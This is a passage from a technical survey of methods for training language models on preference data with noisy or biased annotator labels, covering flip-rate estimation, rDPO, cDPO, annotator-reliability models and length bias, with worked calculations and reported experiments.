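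Truly correct labels are hard to obtain, because even an expert's choice between two good answers is partly a matter of taste. Some differences between expert and annotator will therefore be legitimate. Counting every difference overestimates ε, which covers only the reversals added to that variation.

### Agreement between annotators

When two people label the same pairs, their rate of agreement carries information about their errors, even if nobody knows the right answers. *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which each annotator reverses the true label with some probability, independently of the others. Two annotators then disagree exactly when one of them has made an error and the other has not. If both have flip rate ε, the agreement rate a is

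a = (1 − ε)² + ε² = 1 − 2ε(1 − ε),

and solving for the flip rate gives

ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2.

An agreement rate of 75% therefore implies a flip rate of about 15%. The flip rate is lower than the 25% disagreement rate because each disagreement contains one correct label and one wrong one. The formula also accounts for cases where both annotators are wrong, which count as agreement. With 1,000 doubly labelled pairs, the standard error of the estimate is about one percentage point.

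With unequal annotators the relation becomes

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε₁)(1 − 2ε₂),

which fixes only the product. An agreement rate of 75% fits two annotators who each err 15% of the time, and it fits equally well one perfect annotator and one who errs 25% of the time. A developer who uses a language model as the second annotator needs to know the model's own error rate. If that is 10%, 75% agreement puts the recorded labels at about 19%. With three annotators, the three pairwise agreement rates are enough to separate the individual rates.

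Liang and colleagues report agreement between 57% and 76% on the TL;DR summarisation data and interpret it as roughly 25 to 45% noise, a range that is widely repeated. Their comparison mixes labels from human annotators, the dataset itself, and two language models, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max. The human annotators judged 200 pairs and the models judged 1,000.

Subtracting agreement from 100% gives one side's error rate only if the other side never errs. If both sides erred equally often and independently, the same agreement figures would imply error rates of 14 to 31%. That range does not describe the dataset, because it draws partly on agreement between Llama-2-70B and Qwen-Max, which involves none of the dataset's labels. Only comparisons with the dataset's own labels can help estimate its flip rate, and those estimates still depend on how reliable the other annotator was.

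Close calls cause disagreement too. If every pair has P* = 0.85 and nobody makes a mistake, two annotators agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time. The full relation for equally reliable annotators is

2a − 1 = (1 − 2ε)² × average of (2P* − 1)².

The simple formula ignores the average, which is at most 1, so its estimate of ε is too high. With P* = 0.9 for every pair and 10% flips, annotators agree 70.5% of the time and the simple formula returns 18%. That 18% is the share of labels that favor the worse response, and it includes the effects of both flips and ordinary Bradley-Terry randomness.

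Shared mistakes have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. Two annotators who both prefer the longer answer will agree on wrong labels, and the formula will count those labels as correct. The simple estimate is an upper bound on the flip rate only if errors are independent.

### Fitting the rate together with the model

A dataset with one label per pair provides no agreement rate. Maximum likelihood cannot determine ε along with the policy from the labels alone, even though the exact likelihood contains ε.

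Let q be the probability that the recorded label favours a given response. Under uniform flips,

q = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ(m), so σ(m) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε).

For any ε that keeps σ(m) between 0 and 1, a flexible model can find a margin that reproduces q exactly. If q is 0.74, the data are consistent with a true preference of 0.74 and no flips, 0.8 and 10% flips, 0.9 and 20% flips, or 1 and 26% flips. All four explanations have the same likelihood, so collecting more pairs of this kind will not distinguish them.

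Each pair does limit ε. Because σ(m) must lie between 0 and 1, ε can be no larger than the smaller of q and 1 − q. If the flip rate is uniform, the most one-sided pair in the dataset therefore sets its upper bound. For example, if the recorded labels for some pairs favour one response 95% of the time, the flip rate is at most 5%, however divided the labels are on other pairs.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. In DPO, each response has its own log-probability ratio, so for three responses to one prompt, the margin of A over C must equal the margin of A over B plus that of B over C. Suppose the recorded labels favour A over B 74% of the time and B over C 74% of the time. With no flips, each of these margins is 1.05, and the labels should favour A over C 89% of the time. With 20% flips, each is 2.20, and the labels should favour A over C 79% of the time. This test works only if the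 Bradley-Terry model is accurate enough for the gap between 89% and 79% to be attributed to flips, which is a strong assumption about human judgements of text.

Joint fitting also goes wrong when a network memorises its training labels. Under the exact likelihood, a label's probability is at most 1 − ε. Once the network fits every label individually, the likelihood is greatest at ε = 0, so the estimated rate falls to zero however many labels are wrong. Any such estimate has to use the model's predictions on pairs outside the training set.

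### Anchor points

Liu and Tao (2016), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, showed that the upper bound is exact, and so can serve as an estimator, if the data include anchor points, which are items whose true class is certain. If everyone would choose the first response in a pair, every recorded label for the second must be a flip, and the frequency of those labels is ε.

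With more than two classes, the rates to estimate form a transition matrix, in which the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an item of true class i is recorded as class j. Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2017), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, estimated the matrix by first training a network on the noisy labels. Then, for each class, they treated the item that the network assigned to it most confidently as an anchor point, and used the network's predicted probabilities for that item as that class's row of the matrix.

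Preference labels with uniform flips are the simplest case. The matrix has rows (1 − ε, ε) and (ε, 1 − ε), so ε is the only unknown, and the same procedure could in principle estimate it from a preference dataset. Patrini and colleagues also described two ways to use the matrix. Multiplying the model's predictions by it gives the exact likelihood, and multiplying the losses by its inverse gives rDPO.

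Imperfect anchor points can still give a close estimate. If the clearest pairs have P* = 0.98 and 10% of labels flip, the estimate is 11.6%. Errors in the predicted probabilities matter more, because the method uses the most extreme prediction in the dataset. An overconfident network might predict 0.999 for one pair, which would imply that almost no labels are wrong. A DPO policy stopped early has small margins everywhere, which would imply that many labels are wrong. Using a high percentile of the predictions instead of the maximum makes the estimate less sensitive to a single pair, but does not correct a network whose probabilities are wrong throughout.

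Developers can also create anchor points by planting pairs with an obvious answer, such as a sensible reply next to a reply to a different question. They can then count the annotators' errors on these pairs without using a network. But people probably make fewer mistakes on obvious pairs, so this count probably underestimates the flip rate for the rest of the data.

### What a wrong rate does to the loss

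Since every route can miss, it matters how much damage a wrong value does. Let ε be the true flip rate, ε̂ the assumed rate, and m the margin in the direction of the true label. Write c = ε̂ / (1 − 2ε̂), so that the rDPO loss on a recorded margin is L(m) − cm. If the label survives, the loss is L(m) − cm. If it flips, the loss is L(−m) + cm, which equals L(m) + m + cm. The average is

(1 − ε)[L(m) − cm] + ε[L(m) + m + cm] = L(m) + εm − (1 − 2ε)cm.

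Substituting c and collecting terms gives the formula already used to compare rDPO with UDPO:

L(m) + m (ε − ε̂) / (1 − 2ε̂).

Plain DPO has the average loss L(m) + εm. rDPO with a wrong assumed flip rate therefore behaves, on average, like plain DPO on data with a flip rate of (ε − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂). If the assumed rate ε̂ is lower than the true rate ε, this residual rate is positive. For example, if the true rate is 20% and the assumed rate is 10%, the residual rate is 12.5%. The margins are then still too small, but less so than under plain DPO.

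If the assumed flip rate is too high, the residual rate is negative. The loss then rewards confidence that the data do not support, which pushes preference probabilities away from 1/2. The table shows the preference probability rDPO would learn from unlimited data when the true flip rate is 20%, for a pair with a clear favourite and for a more divided one.

| Assumed rate ε̂ | Residual flip rate | Learned probability, P* = 0.9 | Learned probability, P* = 0.7 |
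|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 0.30 | −0.25 | 1 (unbounded margin) | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | −1 | 1 (unbounded margin) | 1 (unbounded margin) |

The exact likelihood, and with it UDPO, has the same optimum in every row.

Overestimating the flip rate is more serious than underestimating it. An assumed rate ten percentage points too low leaves a residual of 0.125, while one ten points too high leaves −0.25, because the denominator 1 − 2ε̂ shrinks as the assumed rate rises. The smaller denominator also increases the variance of the loss. An underestimate, by contrast, always leaves the optimum between plain DPO's and the correct one.

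This favours underestimating the flip rate over overestimating it. Wang and colleagues concluded the opposite for UDPO, assuming that every true preference is certain. The choice depends on how much of the disagreement in a dataset is genuine. Their assumption may be nearly true for summaries with factual errors, but probably not for open-ended dialogue.

The agreement formula is risky here because it overestimates the flip rate in the same cases where an overestimate does harm. In the earlier example, with P* = 0.9 and 10% flips, it returned 18%. Giving rDPO that value removes the Bradley-Terry randomness along with the flips, and the best margin becomes infinite. Using the 29.5% disagreement rate as the flip rate would be even worse.

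cDPO responds to its assumed rate in a different way. Its average loss matches that of plain DPO at a flip rate of

ε + ε̂(1 − 2ε),

which rises with ε̂ whatever the true rate is. At ε = 0.2, even an assumed rate of 0.1 raises the effective rate to 26%. With unlimited data the best value for cDPO is therefore always 0. A value tuned for rDPO has no special claim to suit cDPO, which weakens comparisons where both methods share one.

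### Correcting labels that have no flips

If the labels are clean, any assumed flip rate above zero is an overestimate. An assumed rate of 10% gives a residual of −0.125, which raises a true preference of 0.9 to certainty and one of 0.7 to 0.75.

Luo and colleagues included this case in their October 2026 simulation. They drew labels from a Bradley-Terry model and ran 100 repetitions of each of twelve settings, which differed in the number of comparisons, the number of features and the spread of the true margins. The table gives the average distance between the fitted and true weights, as a fraction of the length of the true weights. The noise-aware likelihood is the exact likelihood with an assumed flip rate. They attribute it to a 1988 paper by the statistician John Copas.

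| Method | Relative error, no flips | Relative error, 10% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.162 | 0.364 |
| cDPO | 0.239 | 0.443 |
| Noise-aware likelihood | 0.311 | 0.212 |
| rDPO | 0.445 | 0.219 |

rDPO's error is almost three times that of plain DPO on clean labels, but much smaller than plain DPO's at 10% flips. At least in this simple model, the correction starts to reduce error at a flip rate somewhere between 0% and 10%.

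Overestimating the flip rate pushes both rDPO and the noise-aware likelihood towards larger margins. The error is larger for rDPO, which is consistent with its gradient not fading. cDPO instead shrinks margins that were already correct.

These errors occurred even though each method chose its rate from a short list by log-loss on clean validation labels. The lists apparently contained only positive rates, since including 0 would have allowed the corrected methods to fall back on plain DPO. Adding 0 to a sweep is an easy improvement, but it protects against a needless correction only if the validation labels are clean. Log-loss on noisy labels would select 0 even when 30% of the labels are wrong.

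## What a single flip rate leaves out

The estimates described so far give one flip rate for a whole dataset, and practical advice takes the same form. For example, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts most annotation noise between 5% and 20%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that the chance of an error depends on what the annotator is judging. That is right, but how much it matters depends on the pattern of errors. Some patterns of uneven noise only waste information, while others train the model to prefer the wrong kind of answer, which a single-rate correction can make worse.

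### Annotators of unequal accuracy

Suppose half the annotators err 5% of the time and the other half 35%, an average of 20%, and each pair is assigned to an annotator at random. A label's strength as evidence is the log-odds that it is right, log((1 − ε)/ε), where ε is the annotator's error rate. By this measure, a careful annotator's label should have a weight of 2.94 and a careless one's 0.62, but a single rate of 20% gives both a weight of 1.39.

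The difference matters most when annotators disagree about the same pair. If one careful annotator prefers response A and two careless ones prefer B, the single rate gives B a total weight of 2.77 and A 1.39. With the correct weights, A has 2.94 and B has 1.24, so A is the better response with 85% probability. It would take five careless annotators preferring B to outweigh the careful one.

Many preference datasets have only one label per pair, so there are no votes to weigh and the average flip rate is enough to avoid bias. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *RE-PO* that a pool of two annotators can be modelled as one annotator with their average reliability, and rDPO at an assumed rate of 0.2 is still correct on average. Using only the average rate does reduce precision. For pairs with P* = 0.9, a likelihood that does so needs 1.9 times as many labels to estimate the margin as precisely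 as one that accounts for who gave each label.

The average is no longer enough if the two groups label different material. If the careless half labels all the programming questions, the flip rate is 35% there and 5% elsewhere. With P* = 0.9 throughout, rDPO with a flip rate of 0.2 learns a preference probability of 0.7 on programming questions and pushes the margins on everything else towards infinity.

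Annotators seem to differ in reliability. Cao and colleagues estimated a separate reliability for each of the 227 people who labelled MultiPref, a public preference dataset. They found a reliable majority and a sizeable tail of people with lower estimates, and the pattern held for two base models and several starting assumptions. However, the estimates depend on how well each annotator's labels agree with the model being trained, so someone with unusual but consistent tastes would also look unreliable.

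### Close calls and ties

People probably make more mistakes when two responses are nearly equal in quality. Xu and colleagues allow for this by predicting each pair's flip rate from the gap between the model's scores for the two responses, the length of the responses, and how predictable their text is. They chose these features because earlier work linked them to annotation difficulty, but that link is weaker evidence than a measured error rate.

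Label errors that fall mostly on close calls do little harm in themselves. Suppose half the pairs are close calls, with P* = 0.6 and a flip rate of 35%, and the other half are clear, with P* = 0.95 and a flip rate of 5%. The recorded labels favour the better response in 53% of the close pairs and 90.5% of the clear ones, so plain DPO gets the clear pairs nearly right. rDPO at the average flip rate of 20% raises the 53% only to 55%, but it drives the margins on the clear pairs, which needed the least correction, to infinity.

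Annotators can also get easy pairs wrong, for example through a careless click. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded how annotators read the two responses and found that they often did not finish the one they rejected. They could therefore miss something important, although reading less of a response was not associated with more disagreement in that dataset.

In some pairs neither response is better, but the annotator has to choose one anyway. *PLC-DPO* (2026) treats such ties as a third type of pair, alongside clean and flipped ones. A tie has P* = 0.5, so reversing labels at any rate leaves the recorded frequency at 0.5, and a flip rate has no meaning. The arbitrary label still trains the model, and rDPO increases its influence. At a margin of 0 and an assumed rate of 0.2, rDPO's gradient weight is 0.83, compared with 0.5 for plain DPO. The effects cancel over many similar ties,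 but a network that memorises single labels will learn preferences where none exist.

Ties also distort estimates of the flip rate. If a fifth of the pairs are ties and annotators always label the rest correctly, two annotators agree 90% of the time. The simple agreement formula then gives a flip rate of about 5% for a dataset without any errors.

### Disagreement that is not error

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, meaning disagreement caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from disagreement that arises because a task draws on people's beliefs and experience. More careful annotation reduces only the noise.

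*Diverging Preferences* (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in 100 randomly chosen examples from each of two datasets. Some prompts were underspecified, and the two responses answered different but reasonable readings. In other cases, people differed over format, personal taste, or which of two refusals was better. These are not mistakes that an annotator could correct by looking again.

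A single flip rate treats some differences of opinion as error, so rDPO exaggerates majorities even when nobody makes a mistake. At an assumed rate of 0.2, it treats an 80% majority as unanimous. Because opinions divide more on some prompts than on others, a rate that suits factual questions can be far too high for questions of style. Separating error from differences of opinion is hard in practice. *Tracing How Annotators Think* calls it a difficult question whether disagreement comes from different opinions, low confidence or uneven annotation quality.

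### Errors that favour longer answers

Uneven noise is most harmful when the errors consistently favour one kind of answer. Suppose the shorter answer is better in half of all pairs, and annotators reverse 40% of the labels in those pairs but none in the others. The average flip rate is again 20%. Let P* = 0.7 in every pair, so the correct margin is always 0.85. The recorded labels favour the better answer 54% of the time when it is shorter and 70% when it is longer.

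With an assumed rate of 0.2, rDPO leaves a residual flip rate of +0.33 in the first group and −0.33 in the second. The loss therefore still penalises the margin when the better answer is shorter and inflates it when the better answer is longer. The table shows the margins each method would learn from unlimited data. The length bonus, which is half the gap between the two groups' margins, is the margin by which a longer answer would beat an equally good shorter one if the model rewarded length equally in every pair.

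| Method | Margin, better answer shorter | Margin, better answer longer | Average margin | Length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| cDPO at 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Plain DPO | 0.16 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| rDPO at 0.2 | 0.27 | 1.61 | 0.94 | 0.67 |

rDPO brings the average margin much closer to the correct value, but it also nearly doubles the length bonus. cDPO reduces both. In all three methods the bonus is about 70% of the average margin, so changing the global correction hardly changes how much length counts relative to quality.

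The flip rate can depend on whether the longer or the shorter response is better. Liang and colleagues argued that one rate is enough because the order of the two responses is arbitrary, but that argument doesn't cover differences such as length. Letting the rate vary from pair to pair doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The features that Xu and colleagues use stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so their model cannot assign more errors to pairs where the shorter response is better. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) uses a more general description with two flip rates for each pair, one for each possible true label.

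### An experiment with length bias

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues, 2025) describes content-related noise as a mixture in which each label follows either the true preference or one of several biases, and each bias accounts for a fixed share of the labels. A label that favors the longer answer on length alone is wrong only when the better answer is shorter. If 40% of labels follow length and true preferences are certain, the flip rate is 40% for pairs where the better answer is shorter and 0% for pairs where it is longer, as in the worked example.

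They tested this by training Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data after adding length bias to 30% or 50% of the labels. GPT-4 compared the trained model's answers to 150 prompts with those of the model before preference training. Their method, CNRPO, learns each bias from a separate set of examples and then trains the model to avoid it.

| Method | Average length in tokens, 30% biased | 50% biased | Win rate, 30% biased | 50% biased |
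|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 407 | 418 | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| cDPO | 366 | 361 | 33.5% | 29.4% |
| rDPO | 450 | 472 | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| CNRPO | 363 | 352 | 48.9% | 46.2% |

The lengths follow the order in the worked example, with cDPO's answers shorter than DPO's and rDPO's longer. Yet rDPO also had the highest win rate. With only 150 prompts, its 8-point lead over CNRPO at 30% bias could be chance, but its lead of more than 20 points over DPO is too large for that. rDPO's answers may have been better, since it also strengthens what the model learns about quality. GPT-4 may also have favoured longer answers, the same bias that the experiment put into the labels. We can't separate these explanations using the win rates alone.

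Results for harmfulness were less clear. Afzali and colleagues reversed labels so that training favoured harmful responses, then scored the trained models' answers with a reward model that gave higher scores to more harmful answers. rDPO scored slightly lower than DPO when 5% or 10% of the labels were biased, but higher at 15% (3.96 against 3.67). When the data contained both biases, rDPO's answers were longer than DPO's (396 tokens against 380) and slightly less harmful (2.49 against 2.60). All of this noise was synthetic, so the experiment doesn't measure how common such biases are.

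### Why the correction repairs scale but not direction

Plain DPO fits q, the frequency with which the recorded labels favour a response, and Qu and colleagues show that this also holds when flip rates vary from pair to pair. rDPO uses a single estimated flip rate, ε̂, to replace q with (q − ε̂)/(1 − 2ε̂), which multiplies q's distance from 1/2 by the same factor for every pair. Two pairs with the same q therefore get the same margin, even if one has a clear preference and many labelling errors and the other has a nearly even split and no errors.

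Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features such as accuracy and length. The relative sizes of the weights determine how the model ranks answers, and their overall scale sets the size of the margins. The term that rDPO subtracts from the DPO loss pulls the weight vector in the direction of the average feature difference between chosen and rejected responses. If annotators favour long answers, that average already leans towards length, and the correction pulls the weights further that way.

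The bias towards length can be large. Suppose differences in quality and length are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, and quality alone decides the true preference. If 40% of labels flip when the better answer is shorter, and no others flip, the learned weights point 34 degrees away from quality, towards length, and misorder 19% of new pairs. Plain DPO, cDPO and rDPO all give this angle for any assumed flip rate below one half, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it.

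In simulations from October 2026, Luo and colleagues measured scale and direction separately. Their twelve settings combined 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons, 10 or 50 features, and three spreads of the true margins (standard deviations of 1, 1.5 and 2.5). They ran each setting 100 times at flip rates of 10, 20, 30 and 40%. In one design, the flips were random and the features normally distributed. In the other, the features were skewed and the chance of a flip rose along a feature direction unrelated to the true preference.

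The table gives averages over all flip rates. Relative error includes errors of both scale and direction. Angle error, in radians, measures direction alone.

| Training | Relative error, random flips | Angle error, random flips | Relative error, feature-dependent flips | Angle error, feature-dependent flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.162 | 0.150 | 0.167 | 0.153 |
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.383 | 0.666 | 0.591 |
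| rDPO | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.556 | 0.592 |

rDPO reduced the relative error by 36% under random flips and by 17% under feature-dependent flips. It did not improve the angle in either design. Under random flips, the angle error of 22 degrees is mostly sampling error, because flips remove information about the direction without biasing it. More data would reduce it. Under feature-dependent flips, the error also includes a bias that remains however much data there is. At a flip rate of 40% both methods were off by 58 degrees. Methods that judge each comparison separately did only slightly better on average, with 0.566 at best.

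Feature-dependent flips did not always bias the direction of the weights. When Luo and colleagues used normally distributed features, the errors cancelled out and the methods behaved as they did under random flips. But in their design, the chance of a flip depends on a feature, not on which response is truly better. With a length bias, it depends on both, so the weights change direction even when the features are normally distributed, as in the 34-degree example.

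### When scale still matters

Correcting only the scale of the learned reward can still improve a policy. The optimal policy weights the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), so the size of the reward affects how far training can shift the policy from the reference model. Suppose β = 1 and the reference model is five times as likely to write the worse of two responses. With the correct margin of 2.20, the odds of the better response rise ninefold, making it 1.8 times as likely as the worse one. With 20% random flips, plain DPO learns a margin of 1.05, which raises the odds only 2.8-fold. The policy then still writes the worse response more often, even though the learned reward ranks the two correctly.

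This may be why rDPO won more comparisons than plain DPO in the language-model experiment by Luo and colleagues, but did not order test pairs more accurately.

In theory, a developer could compensate for small margins by lowering β. The correction would be imperfect, because flipping 20% of labels shrinks the margin by 52% at P* = 0.9 but by 42% at P* = 0.7. Lowering β also failed against flipped labels in experiments by Wu and colleagues.

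### Where most labels are wrong

An average flip rate of 20% can include regions where most labels are wrong. Suppose a third of the pairs have a flip rate of 60% and the rest have a flip rate of zero. In the noisy third, with P* = 0.9, the recorded labels favour the better response only 42% of the time, so plain DPO learns to prefer the worse one. rDPO with its flip rate set to 0.2 lowers that 42% to 37%, which makes the model more confident that the worse response is better.

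No single assumed rate below one half can undo this, because a global correction never moves a pair's preference probability across one half. Using a separate rate for each pair can reverse the preference. Xu and colleagues show that the gradient in their method reverses once a pair's estimated rate exceeds one half, so the model trains towards the response the annotator rejected.

One-sided bias can reverse the majority preference at a lower flip rate than random flips can. If 70% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, but 40% of labels pick the longer one because of its length alone, the labels favour the shorter answer only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of the time. With that much bias, the shorter answer keeps its majority only if more than 83% of people prefer it.

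Recorded labels alone are not enough to detect length bias, because biased labels look the same as labels from people who really prefer longer answers. Correcting the labels requires outside information, such as trusted labels or examples of the bias. Afzali and colleagues assume they have a separate dataset for each bias they want to remove, and call this assumption necessary.

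## Estimating the reliability of annotators and single pairs

A correction with one flip rate cannot fix a region of the data where most labels are wrong. Finer methods estimate a separate rate for each annotator, each kind of pair or each individual pair. Several of them keep the exact likelihood of a noisy label and change only the value of ε. The more specific the rate, the less data there is to estimate it from, since an annotator may have given hundreds of labels but a single pair usually has one.

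### One reliability per annotator

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the right answers. Xi Chen and colleagues extended the idea to paired comparisons in 2013 with Crowd-BT, a method for ranking items from crowd workers' judgements. It estimates a score s for every item together with a reliability η for every annotator, the probability that the annotator reports the true preference. Annotator k then prefers item 1 to item 2 with probability

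η_k σ(s₁ − s₂) + (1 − η_k) σ(s₂ − s₁).

As Luo and colleagues point out, this is the exact likelihood with a separate flip rate, 1 − η_k, for each annotator.

Crowd-BT learns a separate score for every item, which suits a fixed list of items that people compare repeatedly, but most texts in preference data for language models appear only once. Cao and colleagues' RE-PO therefore replaces the difference between item scores with the DPO margin m, which the policy can compute for any pair. The only extra data it needs is a record of who gave each label.

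RE-PO uses expectation-maximization, an algorithm that alternates between guessing hidden facts and updating a model as if the guesses were partly true. Here the hidden fact is whether each label is correct. The first step calculates the probability w that it is, given the current margin and the annotator's current reliability:

w = η σ(m) / [η σ(m) + (1 − η) σ(−m)].

Equivalently, the log-odds of w equal m plus log(η / (1 − η)). The second step sets each annotator's reliability to the average of w over all their labels and trains the policy on the loss w L(m) + (1 − w) L(−m). This is cDPO's loss with 1 − w in place of the assumed noise rate, and its gradient weight is w − σ(m).

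Suppose an annotator has a current reliability of 0.9 and has labelled three pairs. The model scores the annotator's preferred response higher in one pair, scores both responses equally in another, and scores the preferred response lower in the last.

| Margin of the recorded label | Probability w that the label is correct | Gradient weight, RE-PO | Gradient weight, plain DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
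| 0 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.95 |

The average of w is 0.73, which becomes the annotator's new reliability if the algorithm processes all the data at once. With small batches, RE-PO moves the reliability only a fraction α of the way towards the batch average. At α = 0.1, the value Cao and colleagues used in their main experiments, the reliability falls from 0.9 to 0.88. This running average effectively covers about the last twenty batches in which the annotator appears, so if an annotator contributes one label per batch, the estimate rests on roughly twenty labels.

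Even if the true model is known, 100 labels give only a rough estimate of an annotator's reliability. For a reliability of 0.9, the standard error is about 5 percentage points if every pair has P* = 0.9. It is 12 points if every pair has P* = 0.7, because labels on close calls provide little information about the annotator.

Under the DPO loss, RE-PO turns the training direction towards the opposite response only when the annotator's reliability η is below one half, and then it does so for every label from that annotator. Cao and colleagues attribute this reversal to a very low w, but while η is above one half, RE-PO weakens the label's influence and still trains towards it. The log-odds of w exceed m by log(η / (1 − η)), which is positive when η is above one half, so w − σ(m) is positive too.

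Cao and colleagues estimated the reliability of MultiPref's 227 annotators, but their estimates depended partly on the starting value. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 moved the estimates for the reliable majority closer to 1, but a tail of less reliable annotators remained. Training with these estimates raised Llama-3-8B's win rate, adjusted for answer length, from 36.7% to 41.1% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge. Because the labels were real, nobody knows the annotators' true error rates.

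Their controlled test does have a reference, because they took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added known amounts of noise to copies of UltraFeedback data. The estimates from a 0.5-billion-parameter model closely followed the true reliabilities, both for one annotator and for two annotators of different quality.

### Why reliabilities need a fixed scale

Cao and colleagues prove that the updates reach the true reliability from any starting value strictly between 0 and 1, provided the model's probabilities already match the true preferences and are not all one half. If the probabilities don't match, the updates can converge to the wrong value. Suppose the better response is always clear, 20% of labels are flipped, and a model fitted to these noisy labels gives the better response a probability of 0.8. The updates then converge to a reliability of 1 instead of the true 0.8, because the model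 has reproduced the noise in the labels.

Many datasets, including the UltraFeedback sets that Cao and colleagues used in their main experiments, do not identify annotators. For these datasets, RE-PO treats all labels as coming from one annotator, and its gradient is the same as that of the exact likelihood with a flip rate learned during training. It therefore has the same difficulty fitting the flip rate together with the policy. The starting value also matters. For Mistral-7B, a start of 0.9 gave a length-adjusted win rate of 35.5%, while starts of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.99 gave about 31%.

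Knowing which annotator gave each label can help rank annotators by reliability, but it does not determine how much of their disagreement is error. Suppose two people label the same kind of pair, and their labels favour the better response 95% and 65% of the time. If error-free labels would always favour that response, the annotators' reliabilities are 0.95 and 0.65. If error-free labels would favour it 95% of the time, the reliabilities are 1 and about 0.67. Both explanations fit the data equally well and rank the annotators in the same order.

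Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, fix the scale with outside knowledge. Their setting is a chatbot that occasionally shows a user two responses and asks which is better. They propose taking the responses from two different models, one known to be stronger. If people who judge carefully prefer the stronger model with probability μ, a given user prefers it with probability

1/2 + t (μ − 1/2),

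where t is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin tosses to 1 for careful judgement. In terms of flip rates, t is 1 − 2ε. Expectation-maximization estimates the distribution of t across users and then each user's own value, without looking at the text. Only labels from sufficiently attentive users go into training.

Without a known μ, this method fails for the same reason as before. A user who prefers the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with μ = 0.6, or have an attentiveness of 0.2 with μ = 1. Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few tens of comparisons to measure μ. That many labels are enough when the models differ greatly in quality, but too few when they are similar. With 50 labels and μ = 0.6, the standard error is 7 percentage points, and μ is only 10 points above 0.5. Recognising an attentive user would also take about 100 labels from that user at μ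 = 0.6, compared with about 11 at μ = 0.8.

### Several votes on the same pair

When several people label each pair, their reliability can be estimated from their votes without using the language model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach in Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). Like Dawid and Skene's model, RGPO gives each annotator a confusion matrix, here three-by-three. The rows stand for the true answer (first response better, tie, second response better) and the columns for the annotator's vote. A person who avoids taking sides, for example, has large entries in the tie column.

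The estimation again alternates between two steps:

1. For each pair, multiply the overall frequency of each possible true answer by the probability of every vote cast, given that answer. Rescale the three products so that they sum to 1.
2. For each annotator, recompute each entry of the matrix as a weighted share of votes, using these probabilities as weights. Update the overall frequencies in the same way.

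After convergence, RGPO labels each pair with its most probable answer and drops the pairs labeled as ties. An annotator's reliability score is the average of their probabilities of voting correctly, which are on the diagonal of the annotator's matrix.

A separate calculation decides how much each remaining pair counts. RGPO weights the votes for either response by reliability score and measures how evenly they split with the entropy H, which is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split. The pair's loss is then multiplied by

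½ [tanh((1 − H) / λ) + 1],

where the user chooses λ. This factor never falls below one half, even if reliable annotators are evenly divided. A unanimous pair therefore counts less than twice as much as a maximally disputed one, whatever λ is.

The weight also leaves out some of the information from the first calculation. In the earlier example, one annotator who errs 5% of the time preferred response A, and two who err 35% of the time preferred B. Leaving ties aside, the confusion matrices give an 85% probability that A is better. But the reliability scores add up to 0.95 for A and 1.30 for B, which is close to an even split. RGPO would therefore correctly label A as better but give the pair nearly the lowest possible weight.

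Huang and colleagues assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference, which they describe as a statistical summary rather than the one correct answer. As with RE-PO, people with unusual but consistent tastes will still get low scores, and mistakes that annotators share will go undetected. The matrix could reveal a length bias if the longer response always came first in the data, because an annotator would then have one error rate for pairs where the longer response is better and another for pairs where the shorter one is better. If the order is arbitrary, the matrix averages the two rates.

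### Predicting flips from features of the pair

Where each pair has one label and nobody recorded the annotator, a method can still pool pairs that look alike. Xu and colleagues do this in Flipping-Aware DPO (FA-DPO), which predicts the flip probability with logistic regression:

ε(pair) = σ(ω₀ + ω · h(pair)).

The vector h contains six numbers, an average and an absolute difference for each of three quantities: the lengths of the two responses, their log-probabilities under the policy, and their implicit DPO rewards. Seven coefficients therefore describe the noise in the entire dataset. The policy trains on the exact likelihood with each pair's own ε, which gives the gradient weight

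σ(−m) · (1 − 2ε) σ(m) / [(1 − 2ε) σ(m) + ε].

If the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one with a margin of −1, plain DPO gives the pair a weight of 0.73. FA-DPO gives it a weight of 0.50 if the predicted flip probability is 10%, 0 if it is 50%, and −0.13 if it is 70%. A negative weight trains the model towards the rejected response.

FA-DPO needs no extra labels. It trains the policy for an initial stage, uses what the policy has learned to fit the flip model, and then alternates between updating the policy and the flip model. The initial stage comes first because networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors.

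Because the features don't depend on which response the annotator chose, FA-DPO can identify the kinds of pairs that are often mislabeled, but not which pairs of a given kind are mislabeled. If it predicts a flip probability of 60% for long, hard-to-read pairs, it reverses the training direction for all of them, including the 40% with correct labels. This is still better than training on the labels as given.

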